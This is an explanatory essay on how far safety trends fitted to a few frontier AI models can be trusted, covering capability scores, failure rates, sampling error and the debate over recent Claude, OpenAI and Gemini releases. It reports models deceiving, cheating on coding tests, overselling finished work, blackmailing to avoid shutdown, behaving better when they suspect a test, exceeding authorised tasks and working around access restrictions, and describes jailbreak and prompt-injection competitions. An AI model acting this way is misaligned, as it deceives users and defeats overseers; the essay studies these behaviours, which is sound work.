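# How much a safety trend fitted to a few frontier AI models can show

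## How a safety trend is built from model scores

A safety trend is a fitted relation between how capable several AI models are and how safely they behave. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that produce text in response to a prompt. "Frontier" models are the most capable of them at a given time. An evaluator scores each model on general ability and safe behaviour, plots the two scores as a point, and fits a straight line to the points. Some evaluators use release date instead of ability. If more capable models tend to fail less often, the evaluator may conclude that AI is becoming safer as it becomes more capable. Few developers train frontier models, so the line is often fitted to only three to six points, each based on a few hundred prompts.

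### From a model to a point

The capability score is a number for a model's general ability. It may come from a single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) or from several combined. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined twelve benchmarks to score 26 chat models. They put the benchmark scores on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most across the models. Each model's value on that combination was its capability score. The combination captured 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark results.

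The Epoch Capabilities Index, a running index from the research organisation Epoch AI, works differently, because few models have taken all the same tests. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

α measures how sharply a benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. For ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and an α of 0.21, the expected score is 25% for a model at 140, 48% at 145 and 72% at 150. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and α values together from the recorded results, and fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the values are meaningful only for comparing models.

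Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the approach behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used one number for simplicity, but concede that no single number captures what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the index takes each model's best result on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. If an evaluator then measures safety at one ordinary setting, a point's capability and safety scores describe the same model under different conditions.

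To measure safety, the evaluator collects a model's responses to prompts or scenarios in which it might misbehave. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, labels each response safe or unsafe. The safety score is the share of prompts that get a safe response, and the failure rate is the share that get an unsafe one. When the prompts are attacks, evaluators call the failure rate the attack success rate.

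Some safety scores are average ratings instead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses AgentHarm, a test of whether an AI agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. A model's safety score is one minus the average fraction of each task's grading criteria that the agent met.

Even a simple failure rate depends on which responses count as failures. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used a language model to sort responses to 876 harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Google's Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% of the time and gave partial answers 14.4% of the time. Its failure rate is 21.5% if partial answers count as failures and about 7% if they don't.

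### A five-model example

Suppose an evaluator tests five models, A to E, on the same 200 prompts and collects one response per prompt from each model. The data below are invented, and the capability scores are on a scale like Epoch AI's.

| Model | Capability score | Failures out of 200 | Failure rate | Failure rate on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 36 | 18% | 18.4% |
| B | 145 | 30 | 15% | 15.8% |
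| C | 150 | 32 | 16% | 13.2% |
| D | 155 | 18 | 9% | 10.6% |
| E | 160 | 16 | 8% | 8.0% |

Least squares, the usual way to fit the line, minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The five models have an average capability score of 150 and an average failure rate of 13.2%. Multiplying each model's difference from the average score by its difference from the average failure rate gives five products that add up to −130. The squared differences from the average score add up to 250, so the slope is −130 divided by 250, or −0.52.

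The slope is the change in failure rate that goes with one more point of capability, here a fall of 0.52 percentage points. Over the 20 capability points between A and E, the line falls 10.4 percentage points. Plotting safety scores (82%, 85%, 84%, 91%, 92%) instead of failure rates would turn the line upside down and give a slope of +0.52. The straight line can hold only over a limited range, because it implies a negative failure rate beyond a capability score of about 175.

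Correlation, written r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. Zero means no straight-line relation. In the example, r is −130 divided by the square root of 250 × 78.8, or −0.93, where 78.8 is the total of the squared failure-rate distances. Correlation doesn't measure steepness. If every failure rate in the table were half as large, the slope would halve and r would stay at −0.93. Many studies, including those of Ren and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, use Spearman's version, which replaces each score with its rank and so measures only how well the order of the models agrees. For the example, it is −0.90.

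A correlation of this size is easy to get when there are few points. Any two points that differ on both scores give a correlation of exactly +1 or −1. Ho and colleagues met a milder case when they compared capability measures with the length of task that models can complete. One mathematics benchmark fitted the task data better than their combined score did, with a squared correlation of 0.97 against 0.85, but it had only around ten models in common with that data, and they suspected that this small number explained the better fit.

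### Two levels of sampling

The example contains 1,000 graded responses but only five points. Chance affects both, and a method that accounts for it in one may not account for it in the other.

To score a model, an evaluator samples prompts and the model's responses to them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions, so the test score is an estimate of the model's average over that population. The responses are also random draws, because most models generate text partly at random and may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

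The standard error estimates how far a measured failure rate typically falls from the true rate. For a failure rate p on n independent prompts, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, or 2.7 percentage points for model A. The measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, which is about 12.7% to 23.3% for model A. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Model A's interval may still be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the standard formula gives inadequate intervals on test sets with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints".

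An evaluator who cares only about those 200 prompts faces less uncertainty, because they don't have to account for how the prompts were sampled. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. A difference between two models can be statistically significant for the fixed set but not for the wider population.

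The other level is the sample of models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, scored 28 models on about 330 questions. That gives about 9,240 question-model pairs, but the sample size for its correlations across models is still 28. The study used bootstrapping, redrawing the panel of models 10,000 times with replacement, to check how much a correlation depended on which models were included. This tests how stable the result is but adds no models. Similarly, using 20,000 prompts in the example would measure each of the five points much more precisely, but the trend would still be fitted to five points.

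Nobody draws frontier models at random, so it is hard to say what population they represent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats the models in an evaluation as fixed, because researchers usually choose them on purpose and do not mean to generalise to a population of models. This is reasonable for claims about the models tested, but not for the claim that frontier models in general are becoming safer. The unit of analysis, meaning whatever counts as one independent data point, is the prompt for a claim about one model's failure rate. For a claim about models in general, it is the model, or perhaps the developer if one company's models closely resemble each other.

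### Significance, prediction and power

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the two variables were unrelated. One way to compute it is to shuffle the data. Five failure rates can be paired with five capability scores in 120 ways, and the p-value is the share of those pairings whose correlation is at least as strong as the observed one. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. In the example, the standard test for a slope gives a p-value of about 0.02, but five points are hardly enough to check the test's assumptions.

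A p-value is not the probability that the trend is false, and a large p-value does not show that no relation exists. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice, compared a ranking of five models by intensity of safety training with a measure of their behaviour. The correlation was 0.10, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.85, so the data could neither establish a relation nor rule one out.

A prediction interval is the range in which the next model's score should fall if the fitted relation holds. It is wider than the confidence interval for the line at the same point because it includes the scatter of individual models around the line as well as the uncertainty in the line itself. For a sixth model at 165, the example's line predicts 5.4%, with a 95% prediction interval from zero to about 14%.

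Statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, also depends on the unit of analysis. In a worked example with assumed variances, Miller calculated that a test needs about 969 questions to have 80% power to detect a difference of three percentage points between two models. For correlations across models, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) states that 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 models. The study had six and describes its own correlation as inconclusive.

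### Where the uncertainty comes from

Several sources of error affect a safety trend at once. Scores from a few models can correlate by chance. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, but +0.02 across 18. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture tend to make the same mistakes. Such models are therefore not independent evidence.

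The safety scores also contain errors. A different set of 200 prompts would produce different failure counts. Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Larsen tested four fairly small open models and found that 18 to 28% of harmful requests received different labels across temperatures and random seeds. Rewording a prompt can change a score even when the meaning stays the same, and Messing cites work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Graders make mistakes and disagree, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a language-model grader changes its verdict on close cases even when evaluators fix its version and set its temperature to zero. The capability score is also an estimate. Epoch AI publishes it with a 90% credible interval (a range that holds the true value with 90% probability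 under the statistical model) for every model except the two that set the scale.

### Four claims

How much these errors matter depends on the claim the line is meant to support. The most modest claim is that these particular models differ, for instance that E fails less often than A. For this claim, only the prompts and responses are sampled, not the models, and the comparison doesn't need a line. Because all five models faced the same prompts, the evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that frontier models' question scores correlate at between 0.3 and 0.7 on popular tests, so this pairing removes a good part of the noise. Detecting a difference is still harder than showing that one model's failure rate is below some limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes this as the distinction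 between power and certification.

A broader claim is that more capable released models tend to be safer. The unit of analysis for this claim is the model, and A to E represent models that the evaluator did not test. If developers withhold capable models that fail internal safety tests, the released models could show a favourable trend that would disappear if the withheld ones were included.

If capability causes the change, then making a model more capable, and altering nothing else, would lower its failure rate. Released models seldom allow that comparison. E may be newer than A, with more safety training and better filters, and any of these could produce the same five-point difference. The direction of the effect isn't clear from theory either. Ren and colleagues observe that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents but could do more harm if someone misuses them.

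The last claim is that the next model will be safer. Capability can predict safety without causing it, just as a barometer can forecast rain without producing it. But the prediction assumes that whatever produced the pattern will persist beyond the range of the data, and that the new model will fall near the line. Ho and colleagues give a similar warning about their own extrapolation of capability scores, which does not account for what drives the trend. In the example, a developer could break the pattern by cutting back safety training before releasing a sixth model, however well the line fits the first five.

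## The case that a few models are enough

Some people who build and test frontier models think a handful of releases already shows that AI is becoming safer. They compare a few successive models, find a large change in behaviour and conclude that developers are getting better at controlling what their models do. They seldom fit a line or calculate a correlation. Most of them write about alignment, the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend, so the scores they cite mainly measure deception, cheating and help with harmful requests. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how opinions have shifted. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and he thinks current models are more aligned than he had expected.

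### Three published examples

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI developer Anthropic, sets out the optimistic reading in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He compares four of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2025: Sonnet 4 and the larger Opus 4 on 22 May, Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and Opus 4.5 on 24 November. He judges Sonnet 4.5 far more aligned than the two May models, and Opus 4.5 better still. He also says that OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and rates OpenAI's GPT-5.2 level with Opus 4.5.

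His main evidence is automated auditing. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor tries to make the target model misbehave, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic describes the procedure in its system card for Opus 4.5, the document a developer publishes about its tests of a new model. The auditor could write the target's standing instructions, send it messages, invent tools and their output, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. Anthropic ran about 600 scenarios three times each, for a total of about 1,800 transcripts per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and judge.

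Opus 4.5 improved on the earlier Opus 4.1 by over 60% on the overall score for misaligned behaviour. The 95% confidence intervals in Anthropic's chart don't cover the choice of models, and three runs of one scenario provide less independent evidence than single runs of three different scenarios.

Leike calls the audits "very imperfect", though he thinks no better measure exists. He also concedes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. He regards aligning systems far more capable than people as an unsolved problem.

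Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, claims more broadly in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that as models become more capable, they also become more aligned on several measures, including how well they comply with a written specification of their intended behaviour. He calls his graphs fake because they sketch his intuitions and plot no data. The alignment line therefore has no stated number of models or scenarios and no uncertainty interval.

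Barak concedes that alignment is improving too slowly to match the higher stakes of more capable models. He also says developers have not solved dishonesty, vulnerability to deliberate attacks or reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. He warns that if models began to scheme, researchers would find it hard even to measure their alignment. His post states the hypothesis clearly, but the evidence for it has to come from other sources.

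The third example concerns safeguards against misuse. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. The Institute recorded how long an expert attacker needed to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a system to comply with a wide range of harmful requests. It took 10 minutes with a publicly known attack on the first system and more than 7 hours with a new attack on the second, about 40 times as long.

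This comparison rests on two systems, one category of request (biological misuse) and one reported time per system. The Institute gives the ratio without an uncertainty interval. It says its report is not a forecast, and it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It saw much less progress in some systems, in other categories of misuse and in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It also found very little correlation between capability and robustness across a wider set of models. The UK AI Security Institute's shorter summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, adds that its trends "are not guaranteed to continue".

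### Why a handful might be enough

The changes are large compared with the noise in each score. In the five-model example, model A fails on 18% of 200 prompts and model E on 8%. The standard error of that difference is about 3.3 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5 to 16.5 points. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would add precision. An evaluator can be confident that E fails less often than A without testing any other model. Anthropic's audits use more than 200 scenarios, and Leike considers the changes he describes dramatic.

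Even one attack on each system gives some evidence that one is harder to break when the times differ as much as the Institute's. Suppose both systems were equally hard to break, and the attacker had the same chance of success in every minute of work. The second attack would then take at least 42 times as long as the first in only one comparison out of 43, so luck in the search is a poor explanation for the gap.

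The gap may still have little to do with the six months. The Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems and reports that even very recent ones differ greatly in how long they resist attack. It attributes most of that variation to how much effort developers put into their defences. Two systems from different developers could therefore differ 40-fold on the same day, and a pair chosen for its contrast would show a larger gap than a typical pair.

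Leike also reports that the audits agree with anecdotes, users' impressions and results from fixed sets of test prompts. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 has more than twenty further audit measures, an outside assessment by the UK AI Security Institute and a comparison with other developers' models. The comparison used a version of Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, with 362 investigations per model. Anthropic averaged the scores of three judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which reduces the effect of any bias a judge has towards its own developer's models. A preview version of Opus 4.5 did consistently well on the safety measures, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came close to it.

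Such agreement makes it less likely that a single faulty test produced the result. It is weaker evidence when the same judge applies many measures to the same transcripts, because one mistake can affect all of them. The measures also don't always agree. In the main audit, Opus 4.5 had Anthropic's best result so far on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or endorse their bad ideas. But when Anthropic regenerated 260 replies from real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, Haiku 4.5 did better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributes this to training choices that made Haiku push back more, sometimes harshly.

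Developers have another advantage over outside analysts, because they know what they changed. Leike's example is agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful action on its own initiative, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Anthropic wrote training examples and reinforcement-learning prompts to counter it, and generated data for the system that rewards the model during training. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, Leike writes, the behaviour "went to essentially 0" and stayed there. (A score of zero on a limited set of scenarios is still compatible with a low failure rate.)

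This is better evidence about cause than a correlation across models, though a before-and-after comparison of releases also reflects everything else that changed between them. But it supports a different conclusion from Barak's, because if targeted training reduced the misbehaviour, capability was not the cause. Leike remarks that it would be easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. On his account, the safety of the next model depends on its developer's choices, and a line through capability scores contains no information about those.

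### If the models are the whole frontier

A defender of short trends can also reject the objection that the sample is too small. Only a few companies train frontier models, and evaluators can test every model those companies release. If the list is complete, the models are the whole population rather than a sample, so the trend doesn't need a confidence interval to account for sampling error.

A few models are enough for claims about the past. If models A to E were the only frontier models in existence, we could say that frontier models' failure rates fell from about 18% to about 8% without asking whether five models were enough, just as we can say which of five runners finished first without a significance test. The only uncertainty would come from how well the evaluator measured each model.

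A claim about the next model still needs inference, because that model isn't among the five. Five models give the same limited information about how far the next one might fall from the line, whether or not they are the whole frontier. In the example, the prediction interval for a model at 165 therefore still runs from zero to about 14% even if A to E are the only frontier models.

Leike's own account shows how quickly the pattern can change. Early in 2025, models trained with much more reinforcement learning than their predecessors looked worse. OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in tests, o3 often lied, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he now says "didn't age well". Someone with a complete list of frontier models at that point could have described the recent past correctly and still mispredicted the rest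 of the year.

These arguments also leave out some frontier models. Leike's comparison omits Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5, both of which appear in Anthropic's card. Haiku 4.5 had the best overall audit score of any Claude model before Opus 4.5, even though Haiku is Anthropic's small, less capable line. The improvement is therefore more consistent by release date than by capability.

### Objections to the optimistic reading

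*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputes how well aligned the current models are. It draws mainly on one researcher's work with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on long, difficult tasks with little supervision. In that work the models oversold what they had done, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Other AI models asked to review the work often accepted its misleading descriptions.

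Redwood gives two reasons why audit scores might improve without models behaving better in use. First, developers adjust their training to do well on the measures they have, so scores on those measures may make the models look better than they are. Second, misbehaviour is most common on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. A fixed set of scenarios becomes easier for each new generation of models. Comparing two models on the same scenarios removes one source of noise, but it doesn't test both at their limits.

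The evidence in the post is informal. Redwood acknowledges that its use of the models is unusual and makes misbehaviour more common or more visible. It also can't easily compare Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, because the researcher's tasks changed around when Opus 4.6 came out. The post's strongest evidence is about how much the models misbehave, while Leike's claim is about whether misbehaviour is rising or falling, so both could be right. Redwood allows that Anthropic may have improved steadily from a low starting point. It gives about a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks that are equally hard relative to what the models can do.

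Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. In the Opus 4.5 audit, the model raised the possibility of a test in fewer than 10% of investigations, about as often as Sonnet 4.5 but more often than Opus 4.1. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, awareness of tests rose while measured misbehaviour fell, as the objection predicts. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

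Leike replies that the effect is real but small compared with the progress. Anthropic found that one training dataset was causing much of Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested, and removed that dataset. The resulting model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned, whereas the objection implies that it should have misbehaved more. After examining the model's internal activity, Anthropic's researchers concluded that a much less test-aware Opus 4.5 would score only slightly worse than the actual model, and still substantially better than Opus 4.1. Leike adds that he can't speak for other developers' models.

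That is a good answer for Opus 4.5, but it has to be checked again for each new model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from a system's operator. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this result in *Claude Opus 4.6*, his review of that model's card. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, measured awareness then rose by about 30%, mostly because of how the model phrased its refusals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

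### What happened with later models

The models released in the ten months after Leike's post partly test his reading. On Anthropic's own audits, the improvement mostly continued. In the card for Mythos Preview, a model more capable than the Opus models of the time, Anthropic called it its best-aligned model by a significant margin. Its misaligned-behaviour score was about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, according to the notes on that card. The technology site allthings.how reports that the later Opus 4.7 was modestly better than Opus 4.6 but did not match Mythos Preview. In July 2026, Anthropic described Opus 5 as its most aligned model on the audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures.

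These results don't perfectly fit either a trend over time or a trend in capability. Opus 4.7 was newer than Mythos Preview but scored worse, which counts against steady improvement over time. It was also less capable, so its score fits a trend in capability. Haiku 4.5's result fits improvement over time but counts against a trend in capability.

The audit changed as the models did. Anthropic states in the Opus 4.5 card that it continues to refine its scenarios and scoring. For Opus 4.6, it added pilot investigations in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. The audit of Mythos Preview used real computer tools inside a closed environment. According to *Section 4a* of these notes, that audit consisted of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. Anthropic had nearly doubled the number of scenarios and cut the runs of each from three to two. By Opus 4.8, Anthropic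 reported its main results under the heading of overall harmful behaviour and cooperation with misuse, where the Opus 4.5 card had an overall score for misaligned behaviour.

A score from one card is therefore not directly comparable with a score from another. Comparisons within a card are safer. For Opus 4.5, for example, Anthropic ran every model on the same set of investigations. An analyst could try to use models that appear in two editions of the audit to link their scales, as statisticians link price indices after changing the basket of goods. This works only if the change of audit affects all models in the same way. Adding real computer tools, for example, might expose a weakness in one model and make no difference to another.

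Tests outside the audit give less consistent results. One test gives models coding tasks that cannot be completed honestly and records how often they cheat. According to allthings.how, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both tried to cheat 45% of the time by default. When the prompt told them not to cheat, the rate was 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7. The newer model therefore showed an improvement only when the prompt included that instruction.

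Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports similarly mixed results. The model gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single harmful requests than Opus 5 did. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. In agent tests without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so a general shift towards helpfulness may explain part of the lower refusal rate.

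Anthropic's overall judgement of risk moved in the opposite direction from its audit scores. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, raised the company's assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still "low" for Opus 5.5 and had not changed by the time of Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and which Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) dates to 9 November.

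In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more unintended behaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic says that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. They don't show that Claude was becoming less aligned, since nobody has a comparable count for earlier models, which also had fewer opportunities to act on real systems. But Anthropic's decision to change its risk rating shows that a few incidents outside the audit can outweigh a run of good audit scores.

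The clearest exception to the trend is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October, because it fell short in internal safety and alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had also improved in one respect: it was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to balance that persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. Neither account gives failure rates, so it is unknown how much worse the model was.

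Mint also reports a warning sign in the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulations, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Neither case contradicts Leike's statement about Anthropic's models in 2025. Barak's more general claim does not hold for every new model or every kind of behaviour, though models could still be improving on average despite a few exceptions.

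The shelved model is also a problem for the whole-frontier argument, because a list of released models would leave it out. Suppose the five-model example had a sixth model with a capability score of 165 and a failure rate of 20%. The fitted slope would be −0.10 percentage points per point of capability with all six models, but −0.52 if the developer withheld the sixth.

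## The case that released models show no dependable trend

Researchers who compare models from many developers are often less hopeful than Leike and Barak. They find that a highly capable model can be among the easiest to attack. They argue that the developer and its training recipe (the data and methods used to train a model) predict safety better than capability does. On this view, a trend line fitted to a few recent releases mainly reflects which developers released them. Almost all of the evidence concerns resistance to deliberate attacks, so it bears more directly on claims about safeguards than on claims about honesty or cheating.

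### Two public competitions

The largest data sets come from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan AI, where members of the public win prizes for making AI agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran for a month in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models from eight developers, across 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour tested.

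The researchers also took attacks that had succeeded against some models and tried them on others. They compared each model's average failure rate on these reused attacks with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to fail less often, and the paper calls this correlation "non-negligible". But it concludes that capability and robustness have little or no consistent relation, because individual models depart from the pattern. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capability but differ substantially in robustness, and GPT-4.5 is much more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. Release date also showed little or no relation to failure rate.

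Exceptions like these are weak evidence against a trend, because a few can occur even when the relation is fairly strong. Suppose capability and failure rate both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of −0.5. Of two models picked at random, the more capable one would still have the higher failure rate one time in three.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that covered 13 models from nine developers. It tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for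 Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The correlation between these failure rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, was −0.31, with a p-value of 0.3. Models with similar capability often had very different failure rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the benchmark, but Kimi's failure rate was 4.8%, little more than half of Gemini's. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that model family and training recipe matter more than capability.

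Several features of the competition make its failure rates hard to compare. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 or Claude Haiku 4.5. They took most of the GPQA scores from Epoch AI, so a model's capability and safety scores may come from different settings.

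Gemini 2.5 Pro also has a large influence on the result, because it scores high on both capability and failure rate, which pulls a negative correlation towards zero. Much of its failure rate came from scenarios in which the agent operated a computer through its screen. In these, 16.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.9% in scenarios with other tools. Three of the 13 models could not process images, so they were not tested on the screen-based scenarios.

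Having a model reason more before it answers can raise its capability without a change of developer. The effect on robustness was small in both competitions. Zou and colleagues found a marginal improvement when they turned on reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a negligible one when o3-mini reasoned for longer. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of successful attacks, Kimi K2 failed on 30% with reasoning and 35% without it. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly reports that reasoning models score far higher on capability than other models but have about the same level of safety.

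### Effort as the explanation

The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the variation in robustness to developers' effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's attempts to break models' safeguards, Institute researcher Xander Davies (2025) plotted robustness against GPQA scores, a measure of capability, using data from a Gray Swan competition. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, which published the talk, gives an R² of 0.097 in its summary, meaning that a straight-line fit to capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies saw a mild trend in favour of more capable models, but he credits the large gains to measures such as extra training and separate programs that flag harmful exchanges.

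His best evidence comes from comparing safeguards on a single model. His team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A difference in general capability cannot explain that gap, but the developer had put more work into the biological misuse safeguards. Among the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

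The R² of 0.097 and the correlation of −0.31 may be the same finding. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation, so an R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about ±0.31. Both results use GPQA and data from a Gray Swan competition, and Davies is an author of both competition papers. He doesn't name the competition or give the number of models, so the two figures could describe the same data and can't be treated as independent confirmation of each other.

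FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compares one model from each of four developers under the same conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts generated by an automated toolkit. It estimates what an attacker with this toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate is $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost at more than $14,000.

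FAR.AI argues that security is a choice, because every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. That supports Davies's explanation. But with one model per developer, nobody can separate the developer's effect from capability or anything else that differs between the models. If the two models that best resisted attack were also the two most capable, the results would fit a capability trend equally well. That overlap would occur by chance one time in six if the two rankings of four models were unrelated. FAR.AI also says that its figures reflect its own tooling, that it did not test every attack, and that surviving its tests does not certify a model as secure.

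The idea that training matters more than scale predates all of these models. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 33 models and defences with 18 automated attack methods and 510 harmful behaviours. Earlier work had suggested that larger models were harder to attack, but *HarmBench* found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Differences between families were large. Copyright was an exception. The largest models failed more often there, probably because smaller ones couldn't reproduce the protected text.

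Size is only a rough guide to capability, and a model family rarely comes in more than a few sizes, so each family on its own is weak evidence. The consistency across six families is more persuasive. Mazeika and colleagues also changed a training recipe themselves, training a 7-billion-parameter model against a constantly updated pool of attacks. The strongest automated attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the same attack against Llama 2 13B Chat, a model nearly twice as large. The gain was smaller for attacks unlike those used in training, and the model lost a little general ability.

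### What "not significant" leaves open

The correlation of −0.31 between capability and failure rate was not statistically significant, but with 13 models the usual method gives it a 95% confidence interval from about −0.74 to 0.29. The data are therefore compatible with no relation, with more capable models being somewhat easier to attack, and with a strong protective relation in which capability accounts for more than half of the variation in failure rates.

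The study could also easily have missed a real trend. With 13 models, a correlation has to be at least 0.55 in either direction to give a p-value below 0.05. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about 40% of the time. The 271,588 attempts don't change this, because the line is fitted to only 13 points, one for each model.

Comparing only frontier models can also weaken a correlation with capability, even if capability has the same effect on them as on other models, because their capability scores are fairly similar. Suppose the correlation were −0.6 across a broad set of models. In a group with half the spread in capability, but the same slope and the same scatter around the line, it would be only about −0.35.

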